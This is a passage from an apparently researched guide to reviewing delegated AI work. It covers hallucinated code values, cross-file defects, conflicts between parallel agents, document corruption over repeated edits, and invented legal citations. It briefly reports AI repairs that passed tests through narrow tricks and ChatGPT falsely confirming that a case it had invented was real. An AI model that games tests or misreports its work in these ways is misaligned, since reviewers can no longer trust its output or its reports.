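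The OpenSSL checksum that Copilot invented is an example of a value that no one can work out by reading. A checksum is a long string of digits and letters that a formula computes from a file's contents. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string, so the new checksum can't be inferred from the old one the way version 3.5.2 can be inferred from 3.5.1. The only ways to get it are to run the formula on the file or copy the result from OpenSSL's publisher. Copilot did neither, and the string it wrote looked like any other checksum, so a reviewer could not have caught the error by reading, however carefully.

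This error was fairly safe because the script would have rejected the download. The obvious repair, replacing the checksum with one computed from the downloaded file, is riskier. It removes the error message, but the check can no longer show whether someone tampered with the file before it arrived. Tufano and colleagues advise developers to put such values in the request where possible and to verify every hash, access token and web address that a model supplies.

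### The Patchwork study

Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, tried to count such defects automatically. They call them structural failures, meaning code that looks right on its own but breaks a rule that must hold across the whole project. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, write code for 60 tasks taken from merged changes and closed issues in ten open-source projects.

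The tasks came with four levels of context. Some prompts contained only the task description. Others added 2 to 5 files from the same directory, 10 files chosen by a similarity search, or the 5 to 15 files that the task needed. The models generated 336 pieces of code from these prompts, 192 from GPT-4o and 144 from Claude. Mothukuri and Parizi also ran their detectors on 43 public repositories that people had built largely or entirely with AI.

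| Category | Rule that the code must follow | Findings in 336 pieces of code | Findings in 43 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource coherence | Files exist, functions return what they declare, and data definitions include every field that code reads | 29 | 270 |
| Cross-file contracts | One file supplies everything that another expects from it | 18 | 5 |
| Build and configuration | The project declares every setting that the code needs | 12 | 148 |
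| Dependency hallucination | Every imported package is on the project's package list and in the public registry | 3 | 474 |
| Phantom internal API | Every call matches the function's declared inputs | 3 | 177 |
| Symbol resolution | Every name leads to a definition | 2 | 62 |
| Control flow | The program can reach all its code, and its error handling makes sense | 0 | 16 |
| Security structure | Every sensitive address on a server has the access check that it needs | 0 | 0 |
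| Total | | 67 | 1,152 |

Type checkers missed 65 of the 67 findings (97%), and tests and security scanners missed all 67. These figures are high partly because Mothukuri and Parizi deliberately built detectors for rules that existing tools cover poorly. They also didn't install the projects' packages, a routine step that they estimate would have caught up to three more findings. The 97% is a share of what their detectors found, not of all defects in the code.

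The detector for undeclared settings first lists every place where the code reads a setting in a way that fails if the setting is missing. It then drops the places where the code has a fallback, such as a default value, and reports any remaining settings that are missing from the project's configuration files. In hypertropher-app, one of the 43 repositories, it made seven reports about four settings, including the address of the app's database service. The code had passed a strict type check, because reading a setting is valid whether or not the setting exists. But developers often keep real settings on the server and out of public repositories because those settings include passwords, so some of these reports may point to missing documentation rather than a program that will crash.

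The detector finds mismatched fields by checking each call from one file to another. It compares the fields that one side's data definition provides with the fields the other side reads, and reports any that are read but not provided, such as "username" where the data contains "user_name". It would also catch "amount_due" against "amountDue" if the project defines its data formally. It would miss the library's $300 fee, where only the units differ. The 18 contract findings may also include other disconnects, such as a component that the project registers but never uses.

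The zero for security is weak evidence that the code is secure. That detector groups related addresses on a server and looks for one that lacks an access check the others have. It considers groups of four or more, but reports a missing check only if at least 90% of the group has it, so it can't report anything in groups smaller than ten.

The two models failed about equally often, with at least one finding in 13.0% of GPT-4o's pieces of code and 11.8% of Claude's, but in different ways. GPT-4o produced all 18 contract violations and all eight findings about packages, calls and names, while Claude produced 22 of the 29 resource failures. Each had six undeclared settings. GPT-4o also received 24 tasks that Claude did not, which may explain some of the difference but not all of it. Both models had the same tasks at the two highest levels of context, and GPT-4o produced all nine contract violations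 there. The eight findings about packages, calls and names may come from only three missing packages, since the detector also reports names imported from a missing package and calls into it. These results give some reason to expect differences between models, but there are too few findings, from only two models that are now old, to predict what a current model will get wrong.

Giving the models more context did not reduce the total number of findings. There were 8 findings per 100 pieces of code with the task description alone, 18 with neighboring files, 33 with files from the similarity search and 25 with the right files. The comparison is uneven because the extra GPT-4o tasks appeared only at the two lowest context levels. Undeclared settings disappeared when the models were given the right files, which fits the idea that these errors occur when a model has not been shown the relevant code.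 The kind of task also mattered, though editing several files was apparently not the problem in itself. Tasks that cut across configuration, request handling and data definitions had 45 findings per 100 pieces of code, compared with 16 for single-file tasks and 13 for other multi-file tasks.

Mothukuri and Parizi checked all 20 findings about settings, packages, calls and names by hand and confirmed every one. For the other 47 findings, they refined the detectors until known patterns of false alarms no longer appeared, which is weaker evidence.

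The repository counts call for even more caution. The package detector assumes that a Python package has the same name in code as in the registry, which is the assumption that inflated Churilov's early rates. It also counts real packages that a project forgot to list, so not all 474 findings are invented packages. The paper describes hypertropher-app, with 11 findings, and a stock-trading program, with 92, as the two repositories with the most findings, even though the other 33 with any findings must average more than 30 each. At least one finding appeared in 35 of the 43 repositories, which is probably a fair sign that such problems are common in lightly supervised projects, but the exact totals are not reliable enough to rank the categories.

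### Do structural failures dominate?

Mothukuri and Parizi write that when generated code fails in a real project, the dominant cause is structural rather than functional. Their experiment can't show this, because it did not count functional failures. Like SonarQube, the detectors can find only what their rules cover, so the study would have reported the same 67 structural failures even if all 336 pieces of code had contained a reasoning error. The detectors found no structural failure in 294 of the 336.

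Static analysis also misses many seam defects, so the structural count may be too low. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools on Python code that six mostly older models wrote using outside libraries. The tools found between 14% and 85% of the invented library features, depending on the model and the set of tasks. After reading cases by hand, Miranda-Pena and colleagues concluded that no static method could catch some of them, and put the upper limit for such methods at between 48.5% and 77%. In Python, the type of value a name will hold is often unclear until the program runs, and a static tool can't check a call on a value whose type it can't determine.

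A fairer test is to have people read the code and record every kind of fault. Cai, Liu and colleagues did this for bug fixes in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026). They gave 832 known bugs from Java projects to GPT-5, a Claude model and a DeepSeek model. They then examined a sample of 812 attempted repairs and judged 590 faulty. The table combines some of their smaller categories.

| Main fault in the repair | Number (of 590) |
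|---|---|
| Changed code that was not the cause of the bug | 271 |
| Changed the right code but with the wrong strategy | 109 |
| Used a name that does not exist, or forgot to import one | 76 |
| Fixed only some of the affected cases | 52 |
| Added a wrong or unnecessary condition | 34 |
| Misused a real function | 15 |
| Broke the syntax | 14 |
| Satisfied the tests with a narrow trick, or had some other fault | 19 |

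A wrong diagnosis or strategy accounts for 380 of the faults, or 64%, and missing names and imports account for 76, or 13%. All 76 stopped the program from compiling, as did the 14 syntax errors, so an agent that ran the compiler would have found them at once. If it had fixed them all, wrong diagnoses and strategies would make up 76% of the faults left for a reviewer. About 16% of the faulty repairs passed every test the projects' developers had written.

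This result can't stand for all delegated work either. Fixing a known bug mostly means finding its cause, and the repair usually needs few new connections to other files. The Patchwork tasks included new features that needed settings, data definitions and packages to agree, so there were more seams where something could go wrong. Tufano and colleagues' mixed sample, where seam defects were the most common kind under the broadest definition, falls between the two. A reviewer of a bug fix should therefore start by checking whether the changed code really caused the failure. When a feature adds fields, settings or packages, the reviewer has better reason to start by checking that each one exists and means the same thing on both sides of the seam.

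## Mismatches between the work of several agents

An agent working alone can look up a name it has forgotten, but when two agents start from the same code and work at the same time, neither can look up what the other is about to write. Every request leaves some questions open, such as what a function should return. Each agent answers them with its own defaults, so their code works together only if those defaults match.

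Suppose the library splits its late-fee feature between two agents. The server agent writes a Python function, `overdue_books`, that returns a member's late books and the number of days each is overdue. The page agent writes the Python code that builds the account page from that information. The request doesn't specify the function's return format. The server agent returns a list of pairs, such as `[("B17", 15)]`, where B17 is the book's number. The page agent writes its code for a dictionary, which stores each value under a key, such as `{"B17": 15}`. Both agents' tests pass, because the server agent's test checks for a list, while the page agent tests its page before the function exists, using a made-up dictionary. The agents edited different files, so Git, the program most projects use to record and combine edits, merges them without reporting a problem.

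If the page then looks up the value stored under "B17", Python raises an error, because a list has numbered positions and no keys. But a careful programmer often checks first whether "B17" is in the answer, and Python allows that check on both structures. In a dictionary, it searches the keys and finds the book. In this list, it compares "B17" with the whole pair and finds no match, so the page shows that the member owes nothing.

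### Two agents with related requests

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a benchmark for how well agents handle such situations. Each of its 155 instances pairs a task from a real open-source project with a second request that another developer might make in the same code. In the 70 complementary instances, the two changes must share an interface. In the 85 contradictory ones, the obvious solutions conflict, but it is possible to satisfy both requests. For example, one request might add field selection to a function and the other might add compact output, and the natural way to write each uses the same argument position. Giving each option its own parameter resolves the conflict.

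When one agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had both requests, it succeeded on 62% of the contradictory tasks and 86% of the complementary ones. Two such agents, each with one request and unaware of the other, succeeded on 16% and 57%. These figures cover only 85 of the 155 instances, and the 57% is 20 of 35 tasks. But six setups with open models attempted all 155, and their success rates fell by similar amounts on average, from 60% to 19% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

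Lack of skill doesn't explain most of the drop on contradictory tasks. When Mediratta and colleagues let each agent run the tests for its own request as it worked, joint success reached only 38%, while a single agent with all the tests reached 98%. The 57% on complementary tasks is higher than one might expect from agents with no contact. Both ran the same model in the same codebase, so their defaults probably often agreed.

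### Silent and visible failures

When two changes edit the same lines in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict and stops until someone resolves it. Most failures on contradictory tasks were visible in this way. In 58% of the contradictory failures by parallel Opus agents, each half passed its own tests but no combination passed the joint tests, and 98% of those cases produced a merge conflict. Complementary tasks more often failed silently. In 53% of their failures, the code merged cleanly but the halves used different names, signatures (a function's inputs and output) or data shapes, as with the list and the dictionary.

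When a program resolves a merge conflict, a visible failure can become a silent one. Mediratta and colleagues tried a model trained to resolve such conflicts, but it raised the success rate of two unaware Opus agents on contradictory tasks only from 14% to 16%. The merged code typically satisfied just one of the two requests. A reviewer who learns that an AI resolved a conflict should therefore run the tests for both requests.

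Visible conflicts are common in ordinary projects. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by the same five agents as the earlier studies of rejected and reverted changes. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same project. When the researchers tried merging one such pair from each of several hundred projects, conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs by the same agent and 41.7% of pairs by different agents.

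The difference between those rates is a weak reason to avoid mixing agents. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compared the two kinds of pair within 60 projects that had both. The rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

The follow-up also shows that a list of edited files is a poor guide to conflicts. In 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3%), the two pull requests had changed no file in common. They often started from different versions of the project, so merging them also brought in older edits that neither pull request listed. A trial merge in Git takes a median of 0.02 seconds on a local copy, and Subramanian and colleagues advise trying every pair when checking is that fast. A clean merge shows only that the edits are compatible as text,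 so the library's list and dictionary would still merge cleanly.

### How often silent failures occur

The main evidence that silent failures are rare comes from STALE, a benchmark in *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026). It runs tests on two agents' changes separately and combined, and counts interference only when a test passes with each change alone but fails with both. In one illustration, an agent speeds up a shop by keeping a temporary copy of each price and makes the existing update function clear that copy. Another agent adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. After a bulk update from 100 to 80, the shop still shows 100. All the names and types match, but the second agent had never seen the rule that a price update must clear the copy.

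Xia and colleagues had AI agents redo 417 pairs of merged pull requests from Django, a large web framework. The pull requests in each pair had edited at least one common file, and the agents redid them separately from a shared starting point. Only one of 834 runs showed interference. But 105 of 108 runs (97%) failed when a script changed one of 12 real Django functions while an agent wrote code that called it. The script renamed the function, added a required input or changed the type of value it returned.

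Xia and colleagues initially overcounted interference between the real pairs because they tested each change only against its own task's tests, but the combination against both sets. A change that broke the other task's test by itself therefore looked like a failed combination. Almost all the apparent interference disappeared when they ran the same tests every time and discarded the agents' edits to test files.

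The sample of real pairs is also skewed toward compatible work. Django's developers had already reviewed and merged these changes. In a typical batch, Xia and colleagues then dropped about 36% of candidate pairs because their text conflicted, and another third because the tests didn't behave as required at the shared starting point. This sometimes happened because the later change was written on top of code from the earlier one, so the filtering probably removed some of the most closely related pairs.

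| Result | What it can say | What it cannot say |
|---|---|---|
| 16% and 57% joint success in ParallACT | How well two unaware agents handle requests that interact | How often requests interact, since every instance had to |
| 97% interference in STALE's constructed tasks | What happens when an agent relies on a function that has just changed and nobody tells it | How often this situation arises |
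| 1 in 834 runs in STALE's real pairs | Interference is very rare between tasks whose original changes merged cleanly and passed review | How often agents' work interferes before review, or in pairs the filters removed |
| 19.8% merge conflicts found by Xu and colleagues | Visible conflicts are common between open pull requests by the same agent | How often cleanly merged changes fail |

Mediratta and colleagues cite STALE for the claim that interference occurs in most tasks, but this is true only of tasks built to cause it. No study covered here measures how often silent failures ordinarily occur before review. The best guess is that most pairs of changes don't interact, but that those that do are likely to fail unless someone coordinates them.

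Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, studied a different arrangement, in which a main agent divides one request among sub-agents and assembles the result. They gave 354 tasks to Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code and read all 1,062 runs in which the main agent could create sub-agents. Of the 804 coordination failures they found, only five (0.6%) were missing interface contracts. In one of these, a sub-agent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Nine tests failed in the first combined run, and the main agent had to reconcile the two halves.

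Uncoordinated writing to the same or related files (213 instances, 26.5%), uneven division of work (166) and bad timing (166) were all far more common. In one run, Kimi Code divided 22 commands of a program among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them, although the task had a 40-minute limit. The finished program lacked several commands and passed 92 of 440 tests. A reviewer would see the missing commands as an omission rather than an interface mismatch.

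These counts describe how the agents worked, not the defects left in their code, and they would not include a mismatch that nobody noticed. Still, they are evidence that interface mismatches do not always dominate when several agents work together. A main agent knows the whole request and can run the combined code, which ParallACT's unaware agents could not do.

Assigning agents different roles may change the mix of errors again. In *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation*, Shafin, Rafi and colleagues (2025) had older models act in turn as requirements engineer, architect, developer and tester. Compared with asking one model directly, this reduced missing code but increased mismatched return values and other semantic errors.

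### Specifications, messages and owners

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) deliberately created the list-and-dictionary problem. For each of 51 Python classes, two agents each wrote half the methods. One agent had instructions to always store data as lists, and the other to always use dictionaries. Neither saw the constructor, the code that sets up the data both halves use. The combined code passed an average of 58% of its tests when the agents had full descriptions that named the data structures, and 25% when they had only the methods' names and inputs. With the same loss of detail, a single agent that could see the constructor fell from 89% to 56%.

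Full descriptions more than doubled the pair's result, even though the agents had opposing instructions, but the pair still did worse than a single agent. In a further experiment, showing both agents the constructor along with the full description raised their result to 71%, against 88% for one agent. Because of the opposing instructions, the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to ordinary work, where two copies of a model would often share a default.

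A message can also supply the missing information. In STALE's constructed tasks, the agent received a short, accurate and complete description of the finished change before writing any code, which rescued 89 of 108 runs (82%). In ParallACT, messages that agents wrote to each other during the work helped much less, as the table shows.

| Arrangement in ParallACT | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
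|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Two agents told to agree at checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Two agents that can message and know both requests | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
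| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |

The Opus agents usually discussed the right code, but often too late. Mediratta and colleagues found that recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21–23% before making their first edit. In 59% of the conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents reached a concrete agreement, but many of those runs still failed. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other, and in some, agents caused new conflicts by changing variable names or the order of imports.

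Agents that knew both requests chose an owner for the contested code in 85% of contradictory conversations. Runs with an owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. Owners were not assigned at random, so the pass rates may differ only because agents found it easier to choose an owner in easier tasks. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, which amounts to using a single agent.

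Part of the work can also go unassigned when one agent makes the plan. Li and colleagues describe a rebuild of a Python package called "verifiers" in which five sub-agents were assigned the parsers, utilities, documentation, examples and a mock client. None was assigned the core module, and the finished package passed no official tests.

In ParallACT, having one agent work after the other recovers most of the loss, because the later agent can read finished code. But in 23% of handoffs on contradictory tasks, the later agent largely overwrote the earlier one's work. The first agent's request passed its tests in 37% of sequential runs with such overwriting, compared with 73% of those without it. Showing agents the edit history made overwriting more common, apparently because they mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task. The reviewer of the later change should therefore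 rerun the tests for the earlier one.

Handoffs also fail outside programming. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) simulated a company with 11 agents, each limited to its own role and tools. Strong models often performed more than 80% of the individual roles correctly, but the best model completed only 62% of whole tasks. Errors within individual roles could explain much of this gap, because three independent steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time. The run records are better evidence of a handoff problem, because they show agents passing on jobs without the article text, file or business record that the next agent needed.

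### What conflict detection adds

Chacón Sartori also built a detector that compares the structure of two halves without running them. When the agents were given only names and inputs, 97% of the tasks it flagged failed. With full descriptions, precision fell to 44%, because two halves can store data differently internally and still work together. Across all levels of description, it flagged 63% of the tasks that failed. It can't detect a mismatch when both halves use dictionaries but with different keys.

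Another agent had to merge the two halves, each written from names and inputs alone, into a working class. The detector's reports didn't help that agent repair the code.

| What the merging agent also received | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Names and inputs only | 52.7% |
| Names and inputs, with a conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full description | 88.9% |
| Full description, with a conflict report | 82.3% |

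A report can show that one half of the class uses a list and the other a dictionary, but not which is right. Chacón Sartori concludes that the full description is enough to repair the integration. But a single agent with the same description scored 88.3%, so the merging agent may have rewritten the class instead of repairing it. The experiment gives a good reason to supply the description, but weaker evidence that the original halves were worth keeping.

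Detection may be more useful when the agents have already agreed what is right. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents record each shared interface, and the software that runs them rejects a finished module that provably departs from the record. The agent must then fix its code or revise the agreement, and any agent that relies on a revised interface must read the new version before finishing. The check found a violation in 54% of one set of 104 tasks. Across three benchmarks, average test scores were 28% higher in relative terms than for the same team using free-form messages, and 11% higher than for a single agent. The system also passes useful findings between agents, so these gains aren't due to the interface check alone. The check would catch a module that returns a list instead of a dictionary, but not one that returns an amount in cents instead of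 dollars.

Finding a failure can do harm if the wrong agent receives the repair. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes incidents on a platform where agents build and repair a system's components. When a whole-system test failed, the platform reopened every component that listed the tested scenario, whether or not it had caused the failure. In one incident, two components were at fault, but the platform reopened five, and the agents working on the other three broke code that had been correct. Better tracing later cut the number reopened in such a case from five to two. These are the developers' accounts of one system, with no control group, but they give reviewers a reason to check every component that changed during a repair, not only the one that failed.

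### What to ask for

A reviewer of work by several agents should ask for a list of the interfaces the agents share, showing who defined each one and a test that exercises both sides of it. For the library, the list might look like this.

| Shared interface | Agreed form | Who set it | Test that crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue books, from server to page | Dictionary from book number to days overdue | Server agent, before the page agent started | The real function supplies the real page, and book B17 appears |
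| Late fee, from server to page | Whole cents | A person, in the request | A book 15 days late shows $2.40 |
| Waived fees, between the waiver form and the nightly fee update | None | Nobody | None |

The crossing test has to run both agents' real code, because a made-up dictionary only repeats the page agent's assumption. The test's expected result should come from the request, as with the free-days rule. Messages in which the agents agree can't replace the test, because agents in ParallACT often agreed and then delivered code that didn't fit together.

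It also helps to run the project's full set of tests on each change alone and then on the combination, as Xia and colleagues did. A test that fails with one change alone points to a defect in that change, while a test that fails only when the changes are combined points to a mismatch between them. In the second case, the reviewer can compare the two changes where they interact before any agent starts a repair.

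In the library's list, the waived fees need attention first. Nobody decided whether the nightly update must preserve them, so each agent will have followed its own default, and a fee that a librarian waives in the afternoon may reappear the next morning.

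## Errors in documents, data and reports

Most documents have no equivalent of a compiler to catch errors. If an agent drops a row from a budget or changes a date in a contract, the file still opens and no error message appears. Someone has to compare the new version with the old one to find the error, which is hard when the request was to reorganize the whole file.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this kind of damage across 52 types of professional file, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and Python programs. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, provides the most detailed evidence so far on what happens to a document when a model edits it repeatedly without anyone checking between edits.

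### Editing a document and then undoing the edit

In the benchmark, a model must make an edit and then reverse it. One of the documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit. The model must first split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merge those files back into a single ledger in date order. A model that does both perfectly ends up with the original ledger, so any difference is an error. Other edits to the same ledger include converting the amounts to euros and rewriting the file for a different accounting program.

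If s is the original document and M is the model, one round trip works like this:

- t = M(s, forward instruction)
- r = M(t, backward instruction)
- score = sim(s, r)

The function "sim" returns 1 if the two documents have the same meaning, and a lower value the more they differ. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate version for each type of file. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g does not.

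They needed these special programs because general methods of comparison did poorly. For pairs of similar length, GPT-5.4's ratings of how closely two versions matched explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. AI judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked like the originals. Someone who asks a chatbot whether anything important changed in a contract could get the same false reassurance.

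The main experiment chained ten round trips, each starting from the result of the last, for 20 interactions in total. Each interaction was a new session in which the model received the current files and one instruction. The documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Each came with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the task did not need, as might happen in a real folder.

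### How much survived

All 19 models lost content, and the losses grew with every round trip. The table shows six of the models. Its last two columns cover round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one loss of 10 points or more | Share of all losses that came from such round trips |
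|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% | 96% |

The best three models lost an average of 25% on a weighted score, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. A 25% loss on this score doesn't mean that a quarter of the words disappeared. Short tests also didn't reliably predict the results of longer ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

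Python was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved the programs essentially without loss. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a type of file if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python was the only type for which most models met that standard, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it for just 11 of the 52 file types. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 preserved repetitive and numerical files better than ordinary prose. An agent's reliability with code is therefore little reason to trust it with a recipe collection or a company's earnings statement.

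In a separate test with five types of file, GPT-5.4's final score fell from 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens to 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. In the main experiment, removing the irrelevant files raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Both results suggest giving an agent only the part of a document that it has to change.

### A few bad steps do most of the damage

Few individual documents declined slowly, though the averages did. Round trips that lowered the score by 10 points or more caused at least 80% of the total loss for every model. Laban and colleagues report that the models reconstructed a document almost perfectly in some rounds and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round.

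Their figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro show that most of the damage fell in a minority of runs. Large losses averaged 19.2 points per run and small ones 3.0. But 62% of runs had no large loss, so the other 38% must have lost an average of about 50 points to large losses. Someone who delegates one long job to this model will probably get back a document that is either nearly intact or badly damaged, rather than one with the average loss.

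Better models mainly had fewer large losses. Small losses totaled 3 to 8 points per run for all 19 models, though the weakest had little content left to lose after the first few rounds.

The timing of large losses matters to a reviewer as much as their size. In each of the first six round trips, roughly 4% to 8% of Gemini's runs that had not yet had a large loss suffered their first one. The rate then fell to between 1% and 4%, probably partly because each document had only five to ten different edits, so many later edits were repeats. When Laban and colleagues had four GPT models repeat one edit ten times instead of alternating between several, the final scores were at least 20 points higher. A few clean steps are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be clean, especially if it involves a new kind of edit.

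This is a good argument for checking and saving a copy after each substantial edit. If the library's agent reorganizes the catalogue in ten steps and the result is wrong, the library can use the saved copies to find the step that introduced the error and return to the version before it. If the only check comes at the end, the library may have to discard good work from later steps because the agent did it on a damaged file.

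The losses cluster in time, but they may not cluster in one part of the document. The benchmark records that a round trip lowered the score by 20 points, but not whether the errors were on one page or spread over the whole file. A careless merge can put a wrong date on entries from January to December, so a reviewer who knows which step failed still has to check everything that step touched.

### Splitting, merging and sorting into categories

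Some kinds of edit were harder to reverse than others. Laban and colleagues labeled each edit with the operations it required and ran 14,973 single round trips with GPT-5.2. Scores were lower when an edit involved splitting and merging, sorting items into categories, or knowledge of a special format, and higher when it involved local changes to text or looking up references.

To split the Hack Club ledger, the model has to choose a category for every entry, copy each entry into the right file and leave nothing out. To merge the files, it then has to collect all the entries and put them back in order. A local edit, such as changing how dates are written, can be done one line at a time, and a mistake in one line doesn't affect the others.

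This result gives the seam hypothesis some support, because a split creates new files that have to agree with each other and with the original. But a failure could also come from the model's reasoning. An entry for pizza at a coding event might belong under food or under events, and a model that chooses differently each time has made a classification error even if the files have no other errors.

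The effects are also very small. The correlation between splitting or merging and the score was −0.08, so this operation's presence explains less than 1% of the variation. The number of operations in an edit seems more useful, with average scores falling from 94.0% for edits with one operation to 82.6% for those with five. The correlation across all edits was still weak, because few edits needed that many operations. A reviewer can reasonably start with the step that moved the most content between files, but should not skip the others because of this finding.

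Models are less likely to corrupt shorter documents, so it can help to split a long ledger before the agent starts work. It is safer to have a person do this, or an ordinary program that copies rows by date, because splitting is one of the operations that models do worst.

### Missing content and altered content

A document can lose points because content has disappeared or because it is still there but wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting the main elements in each file, such as ledger entries, before and after.

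Suppose a ledger starts with 100 entries, comes back with 90, and scores 0.70. The ten missing entries account for 0.10 of the 0.30 loss. The remaining 0.20 must come from entries that are present but wrong, perhaps in amount or category.

By this measure, missing content made up 70% to 73% of the loss for the two weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Most of the damage from the two Claude models therefore left the document's length unchanged, so a reader could not detect it by noticing that the document had become shorter.

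The true difference may be smaller than that. In a second analysis, Laban and colleagues labeled individual failures by type, and missing content made up 28% to 43% of each model's failures. The count can also misclassify a deletion. If a model drops one entry from a 100-entry ledger and duplicates another, the total is still 100, so the method counts the loss as altered content. In both analyses, though, strong models mostly alter content.

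Comparing the number of rows before and after is quick and works well for the errors of weaker models, but it will miss most of the damage done by a strong model. Comparing the total of all amounts would reveal a changed figure, but not two expenses that have swapped categories. Someone reviewing a strong model's ledger therefore has to compare the contents of matching entries, ideally with a program, because a changed digit in a tidy table is easy to overlook.

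The labels for altered content include invented material, arithmetic errors, duplicates, broken syntax and changed structure. These labels don't separate seam errors from reasoning errors, so the benchmark can't show which cause more damage in documents. It does show that omissions are a large separate category, even for the best models tested.

### How far the results apply to real work

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later clarification of the paper by its authors, gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and for Python as less than 1% on average. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test in which people check very little between steps, and says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools.

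That description of the test is fair, and it identifies an important limit. The models in the main experiment had to write out whole files at once and could not compare the result with the previous version. An agent that edited only the relevant lines would have fewer chances to alter the rest. But Microsoft, which sells AI systems for office work, gives no measurements of how much its suggested remedies help.

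Laban and colleagues tested one remedy, giving four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, but final scores were 6 points lower on average with the tools. GPT-5.2 lost the least, going from 66.1 to 63.4, and GPT-5.4 went from 71.5 to 68.3. The models still mostly rewrote files by hand, although the stronger ones used code more often. The tools were basic, so these results are weak evidence about commercial agents that developers have tuned for spreadsheets or legal documents.

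The test could also overstate how well models perform. It measures whether the original content survives, so a model can score well without doing what the user asked. A model that left half of the Hack Club ledger unsorted would have an easier merge and probably a higher score. An AI judge found that models carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7% of the steps it examined. The test also excludes common requests such as summarizing a report or improving its style, because every edit had to be reversible and precisely specified.

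Newer models will probably do better. GPT-4o scored 14.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5, and the versions tested are 16 months apart. Nobody appears to have published scores for late-2026 models, so the 25% figure is best read as the result for early 2026 under difficult conditions. The pattern of rare but large failures will probably last longer, since it held for every model from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

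### Invented and misattributed sources

Many of the seams in a report are between the report and other documents. A citation joins a claim to a source that should support it. Sometimes the source does not exist, and the citation is a hallucinated reference like the library's "daysOverdue". Other citations point to a real source that does not support the claim, much as code can call a real function that is wrong for the task.

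The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. That answer was little evidence, because it came from the same system that had invented the case. A search in a legal database would have shown within a minute that the case did not exist.

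In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that cited nonexistent academic work and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Checking that the judgment existed would not have exposed the invented quotation. A reviewer would have had to open the judgment and look for the words.

These cases came to light because somebody tried to follow a reference, so they can't show how common such errors are, or how often reports cite real sources for claims those sources don't support. Unsupported claims take much longer to find than invented articles, because the reviewer has to read the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the sentence in the report, rather than just look up a title.

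The balance may be shifting towards errors of the second sort. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining weaknesses of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. This is one experienced user's impression from trying the model before its launch, not a count of bad citations. Reviewers should still look up citations, because the check is quick and a single invented case can do a lawyer serious harm. But they should spend their reading time on the sources that the report's main conclusions depend on.

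### Correct answers and poor judgment

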